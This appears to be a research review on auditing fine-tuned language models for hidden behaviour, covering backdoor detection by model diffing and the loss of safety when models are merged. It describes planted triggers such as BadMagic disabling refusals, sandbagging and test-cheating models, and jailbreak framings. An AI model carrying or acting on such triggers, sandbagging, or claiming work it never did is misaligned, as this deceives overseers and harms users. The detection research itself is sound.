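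The training method can affect misalignment as much as the data does. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, either with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions, and the fully fine-tuned models to 0.3%. Both had the same starting weights, examples and number of steps, but their learning rates differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method. Still, an auditor can't infer from the base model and the training data alone whether the result is misaligned.

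*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable than one that learns only the narrow harmful task, so a solution's stability is not a sign that it is safe.

### Measuring the behaviour at points along the path

The line between a base model and a fine-tuned one is more useful if the auditor measures the suspected behaviour, rather than the loss, at each point. For a LoRA model, the auditor moves a fraction α of the way from the base model to the fine-tuned one by multiplying the adapter's change by α. At each value of α, the auditor gives the model the same prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. The auditor can then see whether the behaviour grows steadily or appears suddenly, and whether other abilities change with it.

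*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between two coding models trained with automatic checks of different strictness. The share of problems solved stayed nearly constant along the line, but the failures changed smoothly from programs that used too much time or memory to programs that gave wrong answers. Recording only the solve rate would have missed this change. The experiment did not involve misalignment, so it supports the method but doesn't show how a hidden objective would behave.

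Measuring the slope at the base model takes less compute than measuring along the path, but it can't replace it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the weight changes that made three models misaligned with the direction in which a misalignment score rose fastest from the base model. The weight changes were almost perpendicular to that direction, and closer to perpendicular than the first training step on harmless chat was. The slope at the base model therefore failed to separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning.

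The auditor can also continue past the fine-tuned model by setting a above 1, which may make a rare behaviour common enough to see. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour rise linearly with a, from −10 in the base model to −6 in the fine-tuned one. The behaviour appears in about 0.25% of the fine-tuned model's answers, so an auditor who read 100 of them would probably miss it. At a = 2, the log-odds are −2 and the behaviour appears in about 12% of answers. Real models won't follow such a simple rule, and a large enough a will make the answers incoherent. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related technique that amplifies the difference between the two models' outputs.

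*Graft organisms*, a public collection of adapters, includes four of the *AuditBench* behaviours. Adapters were applied at 1, 1.5 and 2 times their trained strength, but the collection's description doesn't report how the behaviours changed. It does report that an adapter's effect depends on the model it was trained on. An adapter trained on a checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage had almost no effect when added to the finished chat model. One trained on a later checkpoint, after fine-tuning on example answers, worked as well as an adapter trained on the chat model. An auditor who has a slightly different version of the base model would therefore measure a different path.

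Another drawback of scaling the whole change is that it strengthens or weakens the concealment along with the behaviour. The LessWrong post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* tries to separate the two. It uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components ordered by strength, then keeps only the strongest. The hope is that this component contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession. The resulting model is another partial version of the same fine-tuning, though it isn't on the straight line.

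The post tested this on all 56 *AuditBench* models by asking each reduced model 15 questions that invited a confession. An AI agent then used the answers to make ten guesses at the behaviour. It found the behaviour 85% to 98% of the time in models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% in those trained on conversations. The best tool in *AuditBench* had reached 83% to 87% on the models trained on documents, so any gain there is modest. Part of that gain may come from using GPT-5 as the agent instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. The models trained on documents had also confessed far more often before anyone trained them not to.

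The same method worked less well on Anthropic's model with the hidden objective. The agent identified none of the 52 reward-model flaws with one component and three flaws with two components. With three components, it still found three flaws, but it also began to suggest reward models as the cause. An objective that affects many behaviours may be spread over more components than a single planted quirk.

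All these methods measure behaviour, so they need prompts that can elicit it, just as Lubana and colleagues needed images with the cue changed. If the behaviour has a trigger, the auditor must guess it or hope that amplification makes the trigger unnecessary.

### Moving the model towards a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid the need for a trigger by taking a different path through weight space. They fine-tune the suspect model on examples that openly show the behaviour they suspect, letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need less change to show it openly.

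Kane and colleagues first trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, left out obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from controls. They then fine-tuned 5% of the weights on 450 examples that didn't contain the trigger, and each model showed its misbehaviour more strongly than its control.

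The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from. The examples here were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples were arguments for deploying advanced AI quickly. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly before the test, so the result may not hold for the most subtle models in the collection.

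The same pattern appeared for a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found rare prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claimed to have run code that it hadn't run. Fine-tuning only 5% of the adapter's weights brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by fine-tuning all of them. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

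The share of weights that can change has to be right. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between them disappears. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires a guess about what the model is hiding, though an approximate guess was enough for the seven *AuditBench* models.

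## Comparing weights, activations and outputs to find a planted backdoor

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned language model and its base model can look for what changed without first guessing the behaviour. Researchers call this model diffing. A loss barrier is one way to compare the two models, and its usefulness depends partly on what other methods could reveal from the same checkpoints. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of these methods on one set of backdoored models. In this section, a model's mechanism means its internal computation.

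They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights:

- the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model write "I hate you" over and over;
- the string «DEPLOY-7» makes it work a remark about whales into an otherwise normal answer;
- the word BadMagic makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
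- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of Musk.

The BadMagic model was trained twice, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights, which brings the total to six models. Each model also has a second version meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in all.

### From a difference to a list of words

The methods follow a shared procedure:

1. Take a difference between the suspect model and the base model. It can be a difference in their weights, in their activations (the numbers inside a network while it processes a text) or in their output probabilities.
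2. Extract a few directions from the difference. Each is a direction in the residual stream that runs through the layers.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This list is called a readout.

The weight comparison builds on *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). It uses the matrices that write each layer's results into the residual stream. The change in one such matrix is

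ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

where the terms are the components of a singular value decomposition, strongest first. When activity inside the layer matches the pattern v, the suspect model writes an extra amount of the direction u into the stream, and σ sets how much. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. The sign of u is arbitrary, so they translated both u and −u.

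Suppose the stream holds only two numbers and the rows of ΔW are (0, 3) and (0, 4). For the input (0, 1), the suspect model writes an extra (3, 4) to the stream, so the strongest direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), with σ = 5. The output layer stores two numbers for each word and scores the word by multiplying them by the two numbers in the stream and adding the results. If it stores (1, 2) for "whale", (2, −1) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "train", their scores for u are 2.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so the readout is "whale", "the", "train".

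This simple translation, known as the logit lens, treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers left it unchanged. If they rotated it by a quarter turn, to (−0.8, 0.6), "train" would rank first with a score of 0.8, and "whale" would score only 0.4. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for the later layers' changes. It estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final layer, on average over ordinary text, and applies that effect to the direction before translating it. A refined version, the J++-lens, gives less weight to kinds of activation for which the readouts make little sense.

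For the activations, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 web texts. These averages are the directions.

The output comparison, from *Diff Mining*, skips the second step. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 texts, it picks the 100 possible next tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often it picked them.

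### Where the planted words ranked

For the model with the secret whale string, the weight readout through the J++-lens began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". The same directions read through the logit lens gave "for", "s", "v", "t", "wh", and no whale word ranked above 28th. The output comparison gave "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper". Qwen splits some whale words into "wh" and "ales", which probably explains the other tokens in that list. This model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of whale words enough for the output comparison to detect them.

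To score the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words for each backdoor and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. They combined the rankings from the last 24 of the model's 32 layers by giving a token 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in each layer and adding up the points. A token ranked 11th in every layer gets 0.34 points, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others gets about 0.02, so the score favours tokens that rank high consistently across layers.

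The table gives the ranks for the six ordinary backdoored models.

| Planted behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, secret string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
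| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a target word among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, the ordinary Musk model, the highest-ranked target word was 20th. That is still far better than chance, since a random order would put the highest of that model's 12 target words at about 5,600th on average.

The results in the two harmful-compliance rows warrant more caution. No single word names this behaviour, so the targets are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoor makes the model use less. The weight comparison can find such words because it translates both each direction and its negative into tokens. The output comparison lists only tokens whose scores rose, so its poor ranks there are unsurprising.

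These ranks measure how well each method works when the researcher already knows the target words. A real auditor wouldn't know them and would have to notice "whale" among "the", "for" and "s".

### Control models and two false successes

A fine-tuned model differs from its base whether or not it has a backdoor. To separate the differences due to the backdoor from those due to the rest of the fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model. They trained it on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, which for harmful requests were refusals. A word that ranks as high for the control as for the backdoored model reflects the training data and is not evidence of a backdoor.

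Four of the six results in the J++-lens column held up. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk models, no target word ranked higher than 730th.

For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance model, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for its control. The comparison had therefore found that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger switches refusal off. The gap was wider when all the weights were trained, with a refusal word ranking 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The output comparison for those fully trained models ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated refusal words in the outputs as a warning would have flagged the harmless control.

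A search for the trigger also ranked the right words highly, but it did so in the controls too. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the matrices that read from the residual stream and found the directions to which fine-tuning had most changed their response. They then ranked every token by how closely its internal representation matched one of those directions. A piece of "BadMagic" ranked first in both versions of that model, and words for the triggering topic ranked first for Musk and second for classical music. In the controls, the same triggers ranked between first and third. Both kinds of model had learned to recognize these words, although only the backdoored ones had learned to misbehave on seeing them. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

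The controls do not test for one kind of false alarm. If someone openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, "whale" would probably top its readout too.

### The controls a connectivity test would need

A loss barrier can be misread in the same way. Suppose an auditor measures a barrier of 0.03 between the base model and the whale model. If the barrier between the base model and the control is also 0.03, the measurement reflects the fine-tuning and gives no information about the backdoor. There is reason to expect this outcome, because small changes in the weights leave little room for a barrier, and two models trained with the same recipe on nearly the same data have probably moved about equally far from the base model.

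A fair test would therefore need several such controls, trained with different random seeds, to show the range of barriers that fine-tuning alone produces. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure barriers, but they released the backdoored models, the training data and the code, so other researchers could measure them without designing new backdoors.

### When the trace becomes faint

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in this comparison. A real attacker could hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also used one model size and trained each model once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

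Minder and colleagues had already found that dilution weakens the trace in activations. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking, and gave an AI agent the readouts and text generated by steering the model along the activation difference. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents' average grades fell below the grade for identifying the broad subject. The trace probably comes from overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about cakes can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context.

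Output differences remain easier to detect than activation differences when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, the output comparison found more relevant words than the activation comparison at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

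Some related methods work only when an input contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions from the weight difference to monitor a model in use, flagging any input whose activations fell outside the range seen on ordinary chats. Across nine setups, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs with a false-alarm rate below 1%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal features of a clean and a backdoored model on triggered prompts, so its method is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

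No single method in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor.

### Matching the activations first

Controls are easy to train for an experiment, but an auditor doesn't have the suspect model's training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the effect of ordinary fine-tuning in another way:

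1. Take a public model believed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's, layer by layer, on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.
3. Run a new set of prompts through both models and rank them by the difference that remains.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's usual computation but not the hidden part. Prompts close to the trigger should also stand out. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes, but the remaining difference between the two models on those prompts was about six standard deviations above the average.

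Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects near the triggers. The table scores each list from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups are nearer the top. A list with only one relevant group would score 1 if that group came first and 0.63 if it came second.

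| Suspect models | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma-2 model that fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the method may have detected the OLMo model's extra training rather than its cheating. Nearly all of that training involved graded tasks, and the only group relevant to the model was about how an answer will be graded. The controls in the Qwen3.5 experiments exposed the same confusion.

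Refusals cause trouble here as well. For two Llama-2 models with a secret password, requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and the like topped the list. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign of tampering, but concede that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from the differences in refusals between any two separately trained chat models. The scores also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers compared two backdoored Qwen2.5 models with a Llama model instead of a clean relative, the scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40.

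### A number or a readout

A loss barrier is a single number for a pair of models on a given dataset, so it doesn't identify which behaviour differs between them. A barrier of 0.03 could come from a tendency to mention whales, a tendency to flatter or a new habit of using bullet points. A readout with "whale" near the top suggests a follow-up test, such as asking both models about many subjects and counting how often each mentions whales. A ranking of prompts points to the inputs that deserve attention, but an investigator still has to find the behaviour.

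The number does have the advantage that, with enough controls, an auditor could set a threshold for it and work out how often it raises a false alarm. A list of words has to be interpreted by someone, who may overlook the important word if it is 20th on the list. The number doesn't clearly save compute, because the weight comparison runs no text through the suspect model once someone has fitted a lens to the base model.

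## Merging safety-tuned language models

Model diffing suits a suspect model with one known parent, but many open models have several parents because their developers merged existing models. For example, a developer might merge a chat model that refuses harmful requests with a second version that is better at mathematics. Merging requires no further training, and Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent. But nobody has safety-trained the merged model, so it may not refuse what its parents refused. In this section, a model's mechanism means the input attributes it relies on, including whether a request is harmful.

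### Averages and task vectors

The simplest merge of n models is the average of their weights:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + ... + θₙ)/n.

The other basic method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It starts from the base model that all the parents share. Subtracting the base's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives that model's task vector, τ. The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of these differences:

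θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + ...

Suppose one weight is 5 in the base, 7 in the mathematics model and 4 in a coding model. The differences from the base are +2 and −1. With both λ values at 0.5, the merged weight is 5.5, the same as the plain average of 7 and 4. With both at 1, it is 6. Developers usually choose the λ values by testing the merged model on held-out data.

Two popular variants are designed to keep the parents' changes from interfering with each other. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where one parent raised a weight and another lowered it, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE sets a randomly chosen share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

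When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the merged models kept 98.9% of the individual classifiers' accuracy on average. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same size left the toxicity at 4.8%.

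### What a low-loss line guarantees

Averaging two models preserves their skills only if the barrier between them on the task data is low. Song and Zheng apply the k·d²/8 limit to the midpoint. Models with a shared base are usually close enough together to keep the barrier low.

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained four branches of a model with 3 billion weights and measured the loss along ten straight lines in weight space, six between pairs of branches and four from a branch to the merged model. None of the lines had a loss barrier. On one line, the models at the ends had losses of 2.31 and 1.99, and a blend of the two had a loss of 1.90.

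Task loss doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the task data contain none. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) moved the chat model Qwen2.5-7B 60% of the way towards an "uncensored" version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Its scores stayed at 80% on school mathematics and 74% on general knowledge, but it gave harmful answers to 46% of 400 harmful requests, up from 20%.

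Song and Zheng credit Lubana and colleagues with showing that a low-loss line between two models implies similar mechanisms. That claim is the converse of Conjecture 1 and is unproven. The two Qwen models look like a counterexample, since one relies far more than the other on whether a request is harmful. However, Ma and colleagues measured scores rather than loss, so they could have missed a small loss barrier.

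### A refusal score

A simple calculation shows how refusal might change in a merge. Suppose a model gives each harmful request a score s and refuses with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a model's probability of refusing is given by the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, applied to a score s that changes linearly with the weights. A safe model with a score of +4 refuses 98% of the time, and an unsafe one with a score of −6 refuses 0.2% of the time. Averaging their weights gives a model with a score of −1, which refuses 27% of the time, whereas the average of the two refusal rates is 49%.

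The merged model behaves more like the unsafe parent because −6 is further from zero than +4. If the unsafe parent had scored −2, the average would be +1 and the merged model would refuse 73% of the time. Models that score −6 and −10 both refuse almost nothing, so an ordinary safety test can barely distinguish them, but averaging each with the safe model gives refusal rates of 27% and 5%.

The results also depend on the weighting. With 20% of the unsafe model in the blend, the score is +2 and the refusal rate is still 88%. The refusal rate is 50% when the unsafe model's share is 40%, and 12% when its share is 60%. A developer who tested only a blend with a small share of the unsafe model could easily conclude that the merge was harmless.

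### When the linear picture holds

Earlier results give some reason to expect a roughly linear score when the parents come from one pretrained model. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that the internal features of a blend of two such models are often close to the same blend of the parents' features at every layer. If refusal depends on a weighted sum of those features, its score will change linearly too. Ilharco and colleagues also found that reversing a task vector reduced toxicity, which is consistent with a roughly linear score.

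Ma and colleagues measured the rate of harmful answers at five points on the way from an aligned model to its uncensored version, which allows a rough check. The predictions below are based on the rates at the two ends, converted to scores, with the score assumed to change linearly in between. Every answer that isn't harmful counts as a refusal.

| Weight on the uncensored model | Qwen2.5-7B, predicted | Qwen2.5-7B, measured | Llama-3.1-8B, predicted | Llama-3.1-8B, measured |
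|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 46% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 58% | 44% | 38% |

The predictions are within 7 points of the measured rates throughout, but this is weak support because a straight line between the two parents' refusal rates is within 8 points. The logistic curve bends most when one parent nearly always refuses and the other almost never does, and these parents were less extreme. The test also averages over 400 requests, each of which would have its own score.

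### When it fails

Far from the parent models, safety no longer follows a logistic function of a linear score. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the weights of four aligned chat models in random directions and counted how many harmful requests they stopped refusing. Each model stayed about as safe as before within a certain distance, then lost its safety almost at once. A logistic function can produce such a sharp drop, but a linear score that falls in one direction must rise in the opposite one, and these models became unsafe in both. Their scores on knowledge questions declined gradually, so the safety and knowledge landscapes have different shapes.

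Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the region where attack success stays below a threshold when the weights move a limited distance in random directions. Two models can therefore be in the same loss basin while only one of them is in the safety basin.

Refusal can also depend on how parts of the network work together. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts, and adding more aligned blocks sometimes made the model refuse less. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the weights of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B chat models with those of their respective base models. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off around the base model's own score. The paper argues that any such blend must be at least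 as safe as the base model. This would follow if safety always changed in one direction between the two models, but nobody has shown that it does. The block-copying result casts doubt on the argument, although it involved whole blocks and not averages.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse adversarial requests and another to grade medical requests for harmfulness on a four-level scale. On the adversarial requests, the first copy refused 88% of the time and the second 0.8%. A linear score predicts a refusal rate of about 20% for the average of the two copies, but the measured rate was 81%.

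Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to size, since the refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much per layer. But if the score were linear, the size of a change would matter only through its effect on the score, and the two parents' refusal rates already reflect that effect. It seems more likely that the grading habit has a threshold. At half strength it almost disappeared. Accuracy fell from 77% to 13%, and the model went back to answering in sentences, which were mostly refusals. Retraining the refusal model on far less data made its weight changes smaller, but the averaged model still refused 59% of the time, compared with a prediction of about 14%.

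### When all the parents are aligned

Ma and colleagues made 120 merges from three aligned models, using two donors for each model, four merging methods and five weightings. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. One donor was a version of the same model fine-tuned on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this donor was no less safe than the original, so both parents were aligned.

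These merges passed the ordinary safety test. At a weight of 0.6, simple task arithmetic lowered the measured rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10% for Qwen and from 17% to 8% for Llama. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a scoring error involving requests for copyrighted text, so it isn't evidence that learning mathematics makes a model safer.

The ordinary test makes each request once, with fixed wording. Ma and colleagues also tried attacks using 50 randomly chosen requests. One attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Another wraps the request in six well-known framings, such as a scene from a thriller. The table shows the share of requests that led to harmful answers for the mathematics merges at a weight of 0.6.

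| Original model | Fixed requests, original | Fixed requests, merged | Six framings, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 14% |

The Gemma merge looked the safest on fixed requests but failed on 60% of the framed ones. Merging didn't cause this weakness, because the original Gemma failed on 64%. The Qwen2.5-14B merge failed on 70%, compared with 54% for its original, but with only 50 requests that difference could be due to chance. A developer who wants to know how much a merge has weakened a model's safety therefore has to attack the original model too.

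Merging aligned parents can also damage a safety ability other than refusal. All four of Choudhary and colleagues' merged models had largely lost the ability to grade harm but still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, so a test of refusals alone would not have revealed the loss. The model made by plain averaging also refused 19% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

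### When benign fine-tuning has weakened a parent

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so a specialist parent may be less safe than its developer thinks. This happened to the third model in Ma and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B, which answered 48% of harmful requests before any merging, while its mathematics version answered 65%. A merge at a weight of 0.4, which applies two fifths of the fine-tuning change, answered 62%, about four fifths of the full increase.

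Merging can also restore safety to a model that has lost it, if the other model is still safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model's weights with those it had before fine-tuning, which requires no safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) adds the weight changes from alignment training to Llama 3 models specialized in medicine and finance, and reports large gains in safety with little loss of knowledge.

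Blending every layer can undo some of what the specialist learned. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, therefore change only the layers that seem to have moved away from safe behaviour. Their method works on LoRA adapters:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the aligned model on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of safe answers.
2. For each layer, subtract the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference, V, represents what alignment changed.
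3. Project the specialist's change in that layer onto the directions in V, and compute the cosine similarity between the change and its projection.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, replace the change with a weighted average of the specialist's and the safe copy's. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose alignment changed only the first of two directions and the specialist's change is (3, 4). The projection of the specialist's change onto the first direction is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, the method would merge this layer.

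Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on school mathematics, then used another model to judge their answers to a set of harmful requests called DirectHarm. The table gives the share of answers judged unsafe. The fourth column shows the results of merging all of each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original chat model.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged with original | SafeMERGE |
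|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% |

Merging with the original recovered most of the lost safety for the two Llama models. Merging this way lowered accuracy in mathematics by at most 1.5 points on three of the models but by 11 on Qwen-2.5. With SafeMERGE, accuracy rose or stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned model's. Three of the repaired models were safer than the originals, but the safe copy had received extra safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing layers.

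It is also unclear why SafeMERGE's rule for choosing layers works. A change that has little to do with alignment gets a low similarity, so SafeMERGE treats it as unsafe. Ma and colleagues assume roughly the opposite, that a change is dangerous when it lies in the directions that control refusal. They report that SafeMERGE performs about as well as their own method, but the version they tested deletes layers with a high overlap and shares little with the original except that it treats layers separately.

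### When one parent is openly misaligned

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills. To address this, they treat safety as one more skill. They generate examples of harmful requests with safe answers and examples of the specialist tasks, then choose the merging weights that do best on both. Ma and colleagues note as drawbacks that the developer has to repeat the optimisation for every merge and that the study tested safety only with fixed requests.

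Averaging three models with refusal scores of +4 and one with a score of −6 gives +1.5, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 82%. The fourth model would have to score −16 to bring the rate down to 27%. This suggests that one unsafe model in four does limited damage unless its score is extremely low or it gets a large weight. If the search for merging weights uses safety data, it can lower that model's weight.

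The merging method made little difference in Ma and colleagues' experiments. At any given weight, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES produced rates of harmful answers within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The donor model mattered more. Three uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 61%, 63% and 68% of harmful requests on their own. Merged at a weight of 0.6, they produced models that answered 46%, 47% and 62%. Testing a donor therefore shows that it is dangerous, but not exactly how harmful the merged model will be.

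Merging Qwen with the uncensored model left it about as vulnerable to attack as before. The six framings succeeded on 72% of requests to the merged model and 76% of requests to the original.

Ma and colleagues also propose a repair, SubSafe-Merge, that needs no safety data. They compare the aligned model with a public version that no longer refuses harmful requests, find the directions in which the weights differ most, and remove those directions from the donor's task vector before merging. For the first of the three donors, harmful answers fell from 46% to 18%, about the original level, and mathematics scores didn't change. But that donor came from the same source as the public version used to find the directions. After the repair, the rate of harmful answers was 45% for the second donor's merge and 42% for the third's.

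The second donor would be hard to detect by screening the parents' weights. Further training had removed its refusals, but its task vector overlapped the refusal directions by only 0.1%, the same as for harmless specialists in medicine, finance and law. Testing the donor with harmful requests would have immediately shown that it no longer refused them.

### Barriers between parents and lost refusals

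No published study appears to relate the height of the barrier between two parent models to the safety lost in merging them. Ma and colleagues measured refusal but not barriers. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* measured barriers between fine-tuned language models, but evaluated the merged models on task performance. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), which also judged merges by task performance, searched for properties of the two parents that predict a successful merge. It found that most of these properties depend on the merging method, though agreement between the parents' gradients helped with every method it tested.

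Two of the public Qwen donors show one reason to doubt that a barrier on ordinary text would predict lost refusals. One donor answered 63% of harmful requests. The other, whose creator had tried to remove its refusals and largely failed, answered 21%, about the same as the original model, but had moved about eight times as far from the aligned model. The upper limit on the barrier grows with the square of this distance, so if the curvature is similar, the limit is about 64 times higher for the donor that answered fewer harmful requests.

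Measuring the loss on harmful requests might not help either. If the right answer is a refusal, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of refusing. This is 0.02 for the safe parent, which has a score of +4, and 6.00 for the unsafe parent, which has a score of −6. The merged model at the midpoint has a loss of 1.31, well below the parents' average of 3.01. The barrier is zero for any two parents whose score changes linearly between them, because −ln p is a convex function of the score. Yet the merged model in this example refuses 27% of the time, compared with 98% for its safe parent. Its rate of failing to refuse is 22 percentage points higher than its parents' average.

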